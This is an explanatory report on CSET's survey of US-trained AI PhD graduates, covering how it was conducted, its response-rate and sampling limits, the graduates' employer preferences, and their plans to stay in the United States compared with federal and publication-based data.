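# The CSET survey of US-trained AI PhDs on careers and immigration

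## How the survey was done and how precise its figures are

Between November 2019 and January 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed people who had recently earned PhDs on artificial intelligence at top-ranked US universities. It asked why they had studied in the United States, what they wanted from a job, whether they expected to stay in the country, and what visa problems they had faced. The questionnaire went to 2,325 graduates, and 254 completed it. Catherine Aiken, James Dunham and Remco Zwetsloot reported the answers in two short papers. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (June 2020), the career brief, deals mainly with jobs and employers. *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, the immigration brief, came out in September 2020, and CSET later replaced it with an updated version.

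CSET was less than a year old when the survey began, and its researchers were studying whether the United States could keep the AI researchers it trains, many of whom come from abroad. In September 2019, *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, by Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, listed questions that policymakers needed answered, including which visas foreign-born AI researchers use, what obstacles they face, and whether AI researchers would consider working for the government. In December, CSET published *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, which drew on the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates. Career histories show where people went to work but reveal little about why, which researchers could ask in a survey. CSET had taken a side on immigration policy, since both reports recommend easier immigration for AI researchers, and it published the first before sending out any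 questionnaires.

Both briefs draw on the same 2019 survey, according to CSET's *Views of AI PhD Recipients*, a later note on a question that the briefs had left out. The respondents were graduates, most of them between one and six years past the degree, though Aiken used both "graduates" and "students" when she talked to Federal News Network, a Washington broadcaster. The distinction matters because most of the respondents had already chosen where to work, which students can only predict. Zwetsloot also took part in a separate survey of AI researchers' views on migration, which Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Skilled and Mobile*, and its results should not be mixed with these.

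### From dissertations to 254 answers

CSET built its own list of AI PhDs from dissertations. According to Aiken and colleagues, the team took the 20 universities in the 2018 *US News & World Report* ranking of AI programmes, which included Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and large public universities such as Maryland and Wisconsin-Madison. They collected dissertations from those universities that contained any of 100 keywords likely to appear in AI or machine learning work, then checked the records by hand to remove false matches. This left nearly 3,500 people who had graduated between 2014 and 2018.

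The survey's method excludes graduates of other American universities, people with only a master's degree, and everyone who trained abroad, so its results don't describe these groups. It could include people who wrote an AI dissertation and then left the field, but this seems a small problem because 84 percent of respondents gave machine learning as their current field.

Next the team searched public profiles and found 2,325 email addresses. Some belonged to people outside the main group of 2014–2018 graduates, because CSET had also gathered dissertations from before 2014 and from 2019 and wrote to their authors if it had found an address in time. These people make up less than a fifth of the respondents. So CSET had no address for at least roughly a third of the 2014–2018 graduates, who had no chance to answer.

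The questionnaire went out in three waves:

- In November 2019 a pilot went to a random 150 graduates. Seven percent answered, and the team dropped two follow-up questions.
- The main wave, in December, had an 11 percent response.
- In January 2020 the team wrote to 109 people whose first address had failed, using new addresses found by hand, and 14 percent answered.

The briefs pool all three waves, but the pilot and follow-up together supplied at most about 25 of the 254 completed surveys. Another 39 people answered only part of the survey. Aiken and colleagues excluded them after checking that including them would not change the results.

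Respondents faced 40 to 45 questions, depending on where they worked and their immigration status, and took 18 minutes on average. Many questions allowed several answers (up to three reasons for studying in the United States, up to five considerations in choosing a job), so their percentages can add up to far more than 100. Other questions went only to a random part of the sample. For example, each respondent rated typical jobs in only two sectors, so each sector received about 100 ratings.

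### What an 11 percent response rate means

Of the 2,325 people who should have received the survey, 254 completed it, a response rate of 11 percent. This is the strictest of the six definitions of response rate in the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Standard Definitions* (2023), because it counts people who may never have seen the email as non-respondents. Excluding email addresses known to be dead raises the rate to 12 percent.

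That sounds low, and it is, but a low rate does not by itself make a survey wrong. The error also depends on how different the silent people are. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the relation as a simple product:

respondents' average − average of everyone sampled = non-response rate × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

At a response rate of 11 percent, nearly all of any difference between the people who answered and those who did not passes into the survey's results. The size of that difference is unknown. In the career brief, for example, 31 percent of respondents said they were likely to consider a government job. If the true share among people who did not reply was 21 percent, the survey's figure is about 9 points too high, which is the 10-point gap multiplied by the non-response rate of 0.89. Had 70 percent of people replied, the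 same gap would have produced an error of 3 points. If the two groups think alike, the error is zero whatever the response rate.

Survey researchers disagree about how often low response rates bias results. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, examined 776 European surveys and found that bias had not increased as response rates fell, though they cite an earlier review of 69 papers that concluded the opposite. Their finding offers limited reassurance about the CSET survey, because it concerns high-quality samples of whole national populations and measures bias by respondents' sex. People with strong feelings about careers and visas could well be more willing to fill in a survey about them. AAPOR's *Response Rates* (2022) advises treating every response rate with scepticism and looking at other evidence of quality, such as agreement with outside data.

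### How the respondents compare with other AI PhDs

Aiken and colleagues compared their respondents with other data on PhD graduates. Men were 74 percent of respondents, which matches other estimates for the field. US citizens were 58 percent, against 55 percent of all people who earn science and engineering PhDs in the United States. Eighty-three percent of respondents worked in the country, at the lower end of the 82 to 92 percent that CSET had found in earlier research on the first five years after an AI PhD. They also compared the respondents with CSET's full list of AI graduates by year of degree, country of work and country of undergraduate study, and judged the match good, but they give no figures for it. Academics are overrepresented, which matters most for the answers about employers.

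The citizenship check is weaker than it looks because its benchmark is all of science and engineering, and AI draws more heavily on foreign students than most of those fields. Zwetsloot and colleagues had themselves reported that 62 percent of PhD students in computer science, information science and computer engineering in 2017 were in the country on temporary status. By that measure, fewer than 40 percent of AI PhDs would be citizens. The comparison is rough, since it covers enrolled students at all universities and not every AI dissertation comes from a computer science department. Still, it suggests that Americans may be overrepresented among the respondents, perhaps by a lot. Where citizens and non-citizens answer differently, the separate figures for each group are safer to use than the combined one.

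Chinese graduates are the most clearly underrepresented group. Eight percent of respondents were born in China, while Chinese nationals earn 16 percent of US science and engineering PhDs. The career brief treats these figures as broadly in line, but in the immigration brief Aiken and colleagues acknowledge a shortfall and suggest that contacting graduates by email may have caused it. Among graduates for whom they could find no email address, 17 percent were working in China, compared with only 1 percent of those with an address.

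This only partly explains why the survey has so little data on people who went to China. Among the graduates whose addresses CSET did have, 20 percent had taken their first degree in China. If they had answered as often as everyone else, there would be about 50 of them among the 254 respondents. Only 21 respondents were born in China. Birthplace and place of study are not the same thing, but the difference is large, and most likely many Chinese graduates received the email and chose not to answer. Because of both problems, the survey probably understates how many graduates have moved to China or would consider it.

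### Margins of error

Even a perfectly drawn sample gives slightly different results each time, simply because it contains different people. The usual way to express this is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, it would contain the true figure 95 times in 100. For a percentage, the standard approximation is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share written as a decimal and n is the number of people who answered.

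For the 31 percent who would consider a government job, p is 0.31 and n is 254. Multiplying 0.31 by 0.69 gives 0.214, and dividing that by 254 gives 0.00084. The square root is 0.029, which multiplied by 1.96 gives 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. The interval runs from about 25 to 37 percent, so the survey is precise enough here to distinguish a minority from a majority, but not three in ten from one in three.

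A group a quarter of the size has a margin of error twice as wide, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n. Most of the immigration findings have wider margins because they rest on small parts of the sample. The margins below are for a figure near 50 percent, where they are widest.

| Group | People | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 254 | ±6 points |
| Non-citizens, wherever they work | 108 | ±9 points |
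| Non-citizens working in the US who gave their immigration status | 69 | ±12 points |
| Leavers (respondents working outside the US) | 43 | ±15 points |
| Leavers who are not citizens of the country they work in | 24 | ±20 points |

In the last group, each person accounts for 4 percentage points. The simple formula is also unreliable there when a share is close to 0 or 100 percent. For 3 people out of 24, or 12.5 percent, it gives a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for such cases, gives 4 to 31 percent.

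Comparing two groups is harder still, because both figures are uncertain. With 69 people in one group and 24 in the other, and shares near the middle, a difference has to reach about 23 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Aiken and colleagues report significance tests for many of their comparisons, mostly at the 95 percent level but sometimes at 90 percent. At the 90 percent level, one comparison in ten will look like a real difference even when the groups don't differ, and the briefs contain many comparisons.

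These ranges account only for chance. They are calculated as if the 254 respondents were a random sample of the graduates CSET wanted to study, and don't reflect who had a findable address or who chose to reply. In the example above, a 10-point gap between respondents and non-respondents shifted the result by 9 points, more than the margin of error for the full sample.

### From student visa to citizenship

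Several of the later findings depend on a graduate's US immigration status. International PhD students typically hold an F-1 student visa, which allows them to work for a US employer for up to three years after the degree under Optional Practical Training (OPT). Every foreign graduate in the survey who had studied on an F-1 could have used OPT. It may soon become much more expensive. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging $70,000 for a first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one (*Optional Practical Training Fees*, 2026).

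Anyone who wants to stay longer needs another status. The most common is the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers. The government caps the number for most private employers, and applicants usually outnumber places, so some qualified people don't get one. The O-1 has a higher standard, "extraordinary ability", which applicants show through evidence such as publications, patents and major awards. Universities often use the J-1 for postdoctoral researchers. People on any of these visas, or on OPT, are temporary residents.

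Green card holders are permanent residents, who can live and work in the United States indefinitely and apply for citizenship after several years. Most of the foreign-born respondents had not been in the country long enough to apply. Of the 69 non-citizens in the country who gave their immigration status, 50 were temporary residents and 19 held green cards, so the margins of error for those two groups are about 14 and 22 percentage points.

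## Which employers the graduates preferred

Three-quarters of respondents said they were likely to consider a job in academia, and about two-thirds said the same of large companies. Interest in the other three sectors was much lower. Aiken and colleagues asked about each sector separately and counted everyone who answered "somewhat likely" or "extremely likely", so one person could be open to all five.

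| Sector | Would consider a job there | Highest-rated features of a typical job |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 75% | Colleagues, research freedom, technical challenge |
| Large company | 68% | Pay, computing power and data |
| Small company | 44% | Growth opportunities |
| Non-profit | 34% | Social impact |
| Government | 31% | Social impact |

These figures measure openness to working for an employer, which is very different from taking a job there. Their margins of error are 5 to 6 points, so chance can't explain the gap between the top two sectors and the rest. The order of the top two is less certain, because the 7-point difference between them would have a margin of error of about 8 points if people's answers about academia and large companies were independent.

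### Plans at the start of the PhD

The survey also asked respondents which careers had interested them most when they started the PhD. They could choose up to three, and 80 percent chose US academia and 60 percent the US private sector. The summary of the career brief and CSET's web page for it both wrongly date these plans to "after PhD completion". Aiken and colleagues give the correct date in the immigration brief and break the answers down further: 32 percent planned on US academia, 12 percent on the US private sector, and 48 percent on either.

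Nearly half of the new graduates were considering both careers from the beginning, but anyone who misses the error could conclude that 80 percent set out for academia and that many of them failed to get there. The answers also rely on memory, often of plans from eight or ten years earlier, and a professor may wrongly remember having always wanted to be one.

### What makes a job attractive

Respondents rated how important each of nine features is in making a job attractive. They also chose up to five considerations that had mattered most when they decided where to work after the PhD. Four features ranked high on both measures: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, freedom to pursue their own research interests, and interesting technical challenges. Between 64 and 70 percent rated each of these extremely important. About half said the same of salary, location and social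 impact. Family considerations and access to computing power and data ranked last.

Location mattered more in the decisions graduates had already made, where 63 percent picked it, and social impact mattered less. Past decisions are probably the better guide to behaviour, since people with no actual offer to consider can favour their ideals without giving anything up.

To find out which sectors offer these things, CSET randomly assigned each respondent two sectors and asked them to rate typical jobs in each, feature by feature, from 1 (extremely unattractive) to 5 (extremely attractive). The random assignment was meant to stop people from favouring the sector they worked in, though a slight bias of that kind remained. If the ratings had a standard deviation of one point, which is plausible on a five-point scale, each sector's average would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so small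 differences between sectors could be due to chance.

Averaged across all nine features, academia scored highest, with large companies close behind. This average counts computing power as heavily as research freedom. Academic jobs scored best on three of the four features that respondents cared about most, so an average weighted by importance would probably give academia a bigger lead. Pay was the only feature on which respondents found academic jobs unattractive, though academia still scored higher on it than government and non-profits.

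### Citizens and non-citizens

US citizens were more open than non-citizens to government work. Aiken told Federal News Network that 37 percent of citizens would consider it, which implies about 23 percent of non-citizens would. Many federal jobs are open only to citizens, so the difference may reflect eligibility as much as preference. Citizens were also more likely to consider working for a small company, while non-citizens were more likely to consider founding one. Aiken and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same interest in start-ups among foreign PhD students in science and engineering.

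The two groups also had different priorities when choosing their first jobs. Among citizens, 43 percent listed closeness to family and friends as a top consideration, and 42 percent listed social impact. Only 12 percent of non-citizens working in the United States listed family and friends, as one would expect if their families live abroad. They were more likely to list salary (61 percent, against 41 percent of citizens), and 44 percent listed immigration concerns, which no citizen did. But when respondents rated what makes a job attractive, the two groups didn't differ significantly on salary. The survey therefore suggests that salary mattered more in the non-citizens' choice of first job, but it gives no clear evidence that they care more about money in general.

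The survey found no significant difference between citizens and non-citizens in their preferences for academia and large companies, but with 146 citizens and 108 non-citizens, it could easily have missed a gap of less than 11 percentage points. Fry and Glennon's *Immigrant scientist career choices and the shape of science* used CSET's career records for 1,769 graduates of the same programmes and found that immigrants were more likely than natives to go into industry. It defined immigrants as people with a first degree from outside the United States, who made up about half of the group. The result held after controlling for university, department, graduation year and publications during the PhD. Americans are probably overrepresented among the survey's respondents, which would tilt its results towards academia.

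### Why government scored low

Government jobs came last of the five sectors on growth, colleagues and research freedom. Respondents also disliked the pay, but pay alone can't explain their view of government jobs, because they disliked academic pay too and academia was the most popular sector. But they found government's social impact somewhat attractive, and they rated its access to computing power and data above that of small companies and non-profits.

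The graduates' low interest in government jobs may partly reflect what they imagine those jobs to be. CSET's later report, *AI Faculty Shortages*, cites a 2020 survey of 398 AI PhD students by the Computing Research Association, which collects data from North American computing departments. About 65 percent of those students were interested in research positions at government labs and agencies, twice the share of CSET's respondents who were likely to consider a government job. Some of the gap must come from differences between the surveys, since one questioned students and the other graduates, and being "interested" is a weaker commitment than being "likely to consider" a job. But the students were much less interested in non-research jobs, whether in universities, companies or government. CSET concludes that the chance to do research matters more to them than the employer.

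Objections to military work could also put people off, although a survey of 160 AI professionals at US companies found less opposition than the protests at Google might suggest. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, found that 38 percent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. Only 4 percent of the people contacted responded, and the question was about funded work at a company, which is different from joining the government.

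Recruiters had approached most respondents about jobs in companies or universities, but only 19 percent had ever heard from anyone about a government job. The sectors that recruit most are also the most popular, but more recruiting might not make more graduates want government jobs. Recruiters may go where they expect interest, and people who want company jobs tend to go where company recruiters look. Agencies may also have few openings for AI PhDs. With only five sectors to compare, any other difference between them, such as the quality of the work, could explain the pattern. Aiken and colleagues say the effect of more recruiting is unclear. An agency could test it by contacting a random half of a list of graduates and comparing how many in each half later applied.

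People who work on government hiring have pointed to a different obstacle, the slow hiring process. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarises a closed discussion that CSET held in August 2024. One participant argued that plenty of technologists want to work for the government but many drop out because hiring takes so long, and many others agreed that this was the crucial problem. If they are right, more recruiting would mostly add to the number of people waiting. Participants also described new hires who expected to "do AI" but ended up doing general IT work, which would support survey respondents' doubts about the job. These are the opinions of an invited group, and the summary gives no figures on how many candidates drop out.

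Aiken and Zwetsloot were fairly optimistic when they discussed the survey with Federal News Network. They advised agencies to stress social impact and to bring their own data scientists to recruiting events, because Zwetsloot thought graduates underestimated the colleagues they would have. He also said that having 30 percent of graduates open to government work was probably plenty to fill many of the government's needs for PhDs. The numbers support him, since nearly 3,500 people earned AI PhDs at the 20 universities over five years, and 31 percent of them is about 1,100, or more than 200 a year. The survey overrepresented Americans, but this makes little difference. If only 40 percent of graduates were citizens, the share open to government would fall from 31 to about 29 percent.

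### Too many academics

A more serious weakness in the survey's ranking of academia above large companies is that academics were overrepresented. They made up 54 percent of respondents, and people in the private sector 38 percent. When CSET coded the CVs of 2014–2018 graduates from the same programmes, it found 34 percent in academia and 60 percent in the private sector. Aiken and colleagues suggest that academics may be more willing to answer surveys and that their email addresses are easier to find. They also report that respondents were most likely to consider jobs in the sector where they already worked, so the overrepresentation of academics inflates the figure for academia.

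The size of the effect depends on how many of the academics would consider an academic job, and the briefs contain no breakdown by sector. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent would.

- Academics then contribute 0.54 × 95 = 51.3 points of the overall 75.
- The other 23.7 points come from the remaining 46 percent of respondents, of whom 23.7 / 0.46 = 51.5 percent would consider academia.
- If academics made up 34 percent of the sample, the overall figure would be 0.34 × 95 + 0.66 × 51.5, or about 66 percent.

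If we likewise assume that 95 percent of private-sector staff would consider a large company, the figure for large companies rises from 68 to 78 percent and they rank first.

The order also changes under much milder assumptions. Let the gap be the difference, in percentage points, between people who work in a sector and everyone else in their willingness to consider a job there. The corrected figures are then:

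academia = 75 − 0.20 × gap

large companies = 68 + 0.22 × gap

If the gap is the same for academia and large companies, their figures are equal when it reaches about 17 points. A larger gap seems likely, since most people are at least open to the kind of job they already have. The survey therefore can't establish that AI PhDs prefer academia to large companies. The low figures for government and non-profits are more reliable, because a correction of this size would not bring them near the top.

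CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages* cites the survey as evidence that PhD graduates still want academic careers. The results support that claim, since even 66 percent is a large majority, but not the report's statement that graduates view academia slightly more favourably than industry. The CRA survey of students in the same report found the opposite order, with 90 percent interested in industry research and 71 percent in academic research.

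### Where AI PhDs take jobs

Newer records look much more like the CVs than like the survey sample. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on the field, puts 65 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in industry jobs in 2024. About a third went into academia. Only 2 percent went into government, whereas 31 percent of CSET's respondents would consider working there.

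Industry's share was higher in 2022, at 77 percent, and academia's share has nearly doubled since then. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities, but the trend may already have reversed. CRA, whose annual survey supplies the AI Index figures, has 2025 data on computing PhDs of all kinds from 63 departments that reported every year. Among those with known outcomes, industry's share fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1 percent in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025.

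Data on first jobs miss people who leave universities for industry later. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers by linking their publications to US Census Bureau job and earnings records. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent over the 2010s and early 2020s. Researchers under 40 drove the increase, and after 2017 they increasingly went to firms that were more than 20 years old and had more than 1,000 employees.

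Pay is an obvious reason. In 2021 the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million, compared with $392,000 in academia (both in 2015 dollars). Akcigit and colleagues also compared people who left for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities. Relative to that group, those who left for industry were earning 63 percent more three years after the move and publishing about 64 percent fewer papers.

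The study is an imperfect check on the survey because its data end in 2021 and it counts every employer outside higher education, including non-profits, as industry. It also seems to include PhD students who had published and were on a university's payroll, so some of the moves it counts are probably new graduates taking their first job. This may be why it finds a growing outflow when *AI Faculty Shortages* did not. That CSET study looked at professors, using reports from computer science departments, and found that industry had accounted for a fairly steady 11 to 18 percent of departures since 2003.

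Respondents rated large companies highest for salary and computing power, although they had ranked salary below research freedom and computing power near the bottom. Some may have understated how much money mattered to them. Companies' offers have also become more attractive. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that Google, competing with Northwestern University for a recruit, arranged for the recruit to meet its co-founder Sergey Brin and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Computing power has probably become more important since 2019 as well. Akcigit and colleagues argue that the cost of the hardware and data behind modern AI has shifted the advantage from universities to large firms.

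A shortage of university jobs could also push graduates into industry, whatever they prefer. According to CSET, the number of new computer science PhDs who went into academia stayed between about 170 and 260 a year from 2000 to 2020, and universities had not created enough posts to keep up with student demand. If the shortage did push graduates into industry, some of those now in companies would rather be professors, and job records understate the appeal of academia. The rise in academic jobs between 2022 and 2024 fits this explanation, but a weak market for company jobs in those years would have produced the same rise.

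## How many planned to stay, and how many do stay

At the time of the survey, 83 percent of respondents worked in the United States. Neither brief breaks this figure down by citizenship, but the notes to their charts contain the counts needed to do so. Of the 146 US citizens, 135 (92 percent) worked in the country, compared with 76 of the 108 non-citizens (70 percent, or between 62 and 79 percent allowing for the margin of error).

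The combined figure therefore depends heavily on how many Americans answered. Domestic students earned only 36 percent of US computer science PhDs between 2015 and 2017, according to *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020). If citizens had made up 36 percent of respondents instead of 58 percent, and each group's stay rate had been unchanged, the combined figure would have been 78 percent.

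Of the 43 who had left, 11 were US citizens and 32 were not. Nineteen of the 43 were citizens of the country they worked in. Unless some of the Americans held a second passport, this suggests that 19 of the non-citizens had gone home and 13 had moved to a third country. The most common destinations were the UK, Singapore, Germany and France.

Most leavers had once been interested in an American career. When Aiken and colleagues asked respondents which careers had attracted them at the start of the PhD, 93 percent named at least one in the United States. About 18 people named none, so at least 25 of the 43 leavers must have named one.

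### How likely they thought a move was

Respondents also estimated, from 0 to 100 percent, their chance of moving to another country. The averages were:

| Where they worked | Within three years | At some point in their career |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% (calculated) | 40% |
| Elsewhere | 42% | 66% |
| All respondents | 24% | 44% |

The 20 percent figure is calculated from the other averages and the number of people included in each. About a quarter of the respondents in the United States gave no three-year estimate.

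Many of these graduates may be unwilling to rule out a move over several decades, so an average of 40 percent doesn't mean that 40 percent of them plan to leave. A move "at some point" could also be a two-year job abroad followed by a return.

The wording of such questions seems to matter a lot. In the separate 2019 survey of AI conference authors, Zwetsloot and colleagues showed people a list of countries and asked which ones they had more than a 25 percent chance of moving to within three years. Only 37 percent of those living in the United States chose none. That makes them look far more mobile than CSET's respondents, though the conference authors included students and the question covered moves for study. Still, people in the United States were the most likely to choose none. The share was 23 percent in Germany and 21 percent in France.

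Among CSET's respondents abroad, 95 percent said they were somewhat or extremely likely to move to the United States at some point. This figure is probably based on only about 22 answers, because the brief lists 44 answers about moving to the United States, and CSET randomly asked some respondents about the next three years and others about their whole career. If 21 of 22 people gave that answer, the Wilson interval is 78 to 99 percent.

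The scale also had only three options, and the lowest was "not at all likely", so anyone who could imagine moving had to choose at least "somewhat". By the same measure, 76 percent of respondents outside Canada were likely to move there, and 71 percent of those outside the UK were likely to move to the UK. The United States still came first, but Aiken and colleagues overstate this when they write in their summary that nearly all respondents work in the country or "plan to return".

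### Answers about China

Eighty-six percent of respondents said they were not at all likely to move to China at any point. Of the 21 respondents born in China, 15 (71 percent) gave some likelihood of moving there, compared with about 7 percent of everyone else.

The 86 percent is probably too high because Chinese graduates are underrepresented among the respondents. Chinese students earned 24 percent of US computer science PhDs in 2015–17. If people born in China had made up that share of the respondents and answered the same way, the figure would have been about 77 percent.

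The published figure of 86 percent who would rule out moving to China may also mix two time frames. Thirty-two people gave some likelihood of moving there. That is 13 percent of the 250 who answered about China, which roughly fits the published figure, but 26 percent of the 124 whom CSET assigned to the career question. Aiken and colleagues therefore seem to have pooled the answers for both time frames. If so, fewer than 86 percent would rule out China over a whole career.

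The 71 percent comes from only 21 people, so the true figure could easily be between 50 and 86 percent. But the survey of conference authors also found a lot of interest in returning. Among researchers with a first degree from China, 53 percent put their chance of moving there within three years above 25 percent.

Far fewer have left. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

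The sample includes people who had already built careers in the United States by 2019, and they were probably less likely to leave than new graduates. A simple count also gives every departure equal weight. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon and later founded Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

### Plans for permanent residence

According to the summary of the immigration brief, 74 percent of non-citizens working in the United States planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship. The body of the brief gives that figure only for the 50 temporary residents. Among the 19 green card holders, 44 percent planned to apply for citizenship. Across both groups, about 45 of 69 people, or 65 percent, planned to apply.

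Even the corrected figure is a poor measure of who intends to stay, because green card holders can stay without becoming citizens. Someone who doesn't want citizenship, perhaps because it would mean giving up another passport, may still plan to stay. A better measure combines the 19 people who already had a green card with the 37 temporary residents who planned to apply for permanent status. They make up 56 of the 69, or 81 percent. Most of the other temporary residents were undecided, and only a small minority had no plans to apply.

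Temporary residents in other countries were much less likely to plan to stay. Based on the published percentages, only about 6 of the 17 planned to apply for permanent status in the country where they lived.

### What AI PhDs did after graduating

CSET's study of 2,000 AI PhD careers, *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, is the closest comparison with the survey. CSET found that around 90 percent of international graduates took a US job after graduating and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. The rate was above 90 percent for graduates from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, and about 75 percent for Europeans. Fewer than 20 percent of those who left went to China.

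Zwetsloot reported in Good Authority, a site where political scientists comment on current affairs, that the share who stayed immediately after graduating was about the same in 2018 as in 2014. The data stop five years after the degree, so they don't show whether people left later.

Aiken and colleagues checked the survey's 83 percent against a range of 82 to 92 percent from this study. They treat that range as covering all US AI PhDs, but CSET's summary of the study gives its figures of around 90 and more than 80 percent for international graduates only, as does CSET's press release, *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work*. Those figures are so close to the 82 to 92 percent that the range almost certainly covers only international graduates.

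If so, it should be compared with the 70 percent of non-citizens, which is at least 12 points too low. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the margin of error reaches only 79 percent. The shortage of Chinese respondents, who tend to stay, probably accounts for no more than about 3 points. People who left may have been more willing to answer, or easier to reach because more of them worked at universities, but the briefs don't give the figures needed to test either idea.

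CSET's career records also suggest that Americans are overrepresented among the respondents. According to Fry and Glennon's *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (2025), over half of the graduates in those records had a first degree from outside the United States. Among the survey's 254 respondents, 97 did (38 percent). This is hard to reconcile with Aiken and colleagues' judgement that the respondents matched CSET's full list of graduates by country of undergraduate study.

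These two problems partly cancel out. Surveying too few non-citizens raises the overall share working in the United States, but including too many non-citizens who left lowers it. The overall figure of 83 percent can therefore look about right even if the survey has the wrong mix of people.

### Federal surveys of foreign graduates

Two federal surveys can be used to compare plans with outcomes on a much larger scale, although not for AI alone. The Survey of Earned Doctorates asks everyone who receives a US PhD where they intend to live the following year, and more than 90 percent respond. The Survey of Doctorate Recipients surveys a sample of graduates later in their careers.

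In a 2022 CSET study, Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot used the follow-up survey and found that about 77 percent of more than 178,000 international graduates who had earned science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) PhDs between 2000 and 2015 were living in the United States in February 2017. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal agency that runs both surveys, published newer figures in *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025). It found that 73 percent of the 2017–19 graduates on temporary visas were in the country in 2023.

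| Foreign graduates | From China | From India | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to stay, STEM PhDs of 2012–17 | 87% | 91% | 82% (calculated) |
| Living in the US in 2017, STEM PhDs of 2000–15 | 90% | 87% | 77% |
| Living in the US in 2023, science and engineering PhDs of 2017–19 | 83% | 86% | 73% |

The rows cover different years and somewhat different groups, so they don't follow the same people over time. Still, they suggest that plans predict who stays fairly well for graduates from China and India, and less well for graduates from all other countries. About 75 percent of graduates from those other countries intended to stay, while roughly 65 percent of the later samples were found in the United States.

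An older federal report, *Expected stay rates of US and foreign doctoral graduates diverge with time* (2014), found a similar pattern. The share of US citizens who stayed in the country was close to the 96 percent who had planned to, but for people on temporary visas there was a larger gap between the share who planned to stay and the share who did.

The CSET survey's 70 percent for non-citizens is consistent with these federal figures, since both 73 and 77 percent are within its margin of error. In 2017, 87 percent of international computer science graduates intended to stay, the highest share of any STEM field, which suggests that AI graduates stay more often than other scientists. But the 2022 CSET study found no field with consistently higher stay rates. CSET's career data could also slightly overstate how many stay if people who went home were harder to trace online. A true rate of around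 80 percent five years after the degree would fit most of this evidence.

### Tracing graduates through their publications

The federal follow-up survey samples only around 10 percent of past graduates in each round, and people abroad are less likely to be sampled or to respond. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, avoided these problems by matching people who had earned US STEM PhDs between 1980 and 2019 to their later papers, through 2024. They assumed that each author lived in their employer's country.

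About 10 percent of graduates had left the United States within five years and 25 percent within 15. In AI, between 20 and 30 percent had left within 15 years. These rates include US citizens, so they understate how often foreign graduates leave. Shvadron and colleagues also report that the five-year rate is about a quarter of the foreign share of graduates, and the 15-year rate about half. If only foreign graduates had left, these would be the proportions of them who did. Some Americans also left, so the real proportions must be lower.

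The study counts only people it could link to at least five publications. It therefore misses many graduates who took company jobs and stopped publishing, a serious gap in AI, where most PhDs go into industry. If academics move between countries more often than company staff, the study overstates how many AI PhDs leave.

These records suggest that the survey respondents overestimated their chances of moving soon. Those working in the United States put their chance of leaving within three years at 20 percent on average. At a steady pace, 31 percent would leave within five years, about three times the rate that Shvadron and colleagues found. Their estimate of 40 percent over a whole career is more plausible, since departures continue well beyond the fifth year and a career lasts much longer than 15 years.

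### Plans since 2025

The newest federal data on intentions cover 2024 graduates. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay* reports that 75.8 percent across all fields intended to stay, up from 72.0 percent in 2018 and slightly below the 76.2 percent of 2023. These figures show no sign of declining interest through 2024, but the graduates made their plans before the Trump administration tightened its policies on research funding and international students in 2025.

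Young biomedical researchers reacted quickly to those changes, as Powell (2026) reports in *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* In March 2025, a team that included Raffaella Sadun of Harvard Business School contacted more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdocs. It asked them how likely they were to stay in the United States and how likely they had been six months earlier. Almost a quarter of those who had previously expected to stay no longer thought it likely.

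That is a large shift in half a year, but it probably overstates the net change. It leaves out anyone who had become more inclined to stay, and anxious people may overestimate how confident they used to be. Biomedical researchers also depend more on federal grants than AI PhDs, most of whom can find work at companies.

Behaviour may now be changing too. Alonso (2026), in *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026*, reports that the number of people working on OPT fell in autumn 2026 for the first time in five years. International graduate enrolment fell by 15 percent. The OPT figure covers graduates at every level and in every field, and it could have fallen because fewer people finished a degree, fewer wanted to stay, or fewer managed to. The fall in enrolment is a clearer warning for AI, because if fewer people come to study, fewer researchers will remain in the country, even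 if the stay rate is high.

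## Visa difficulties and the case for immigration reform

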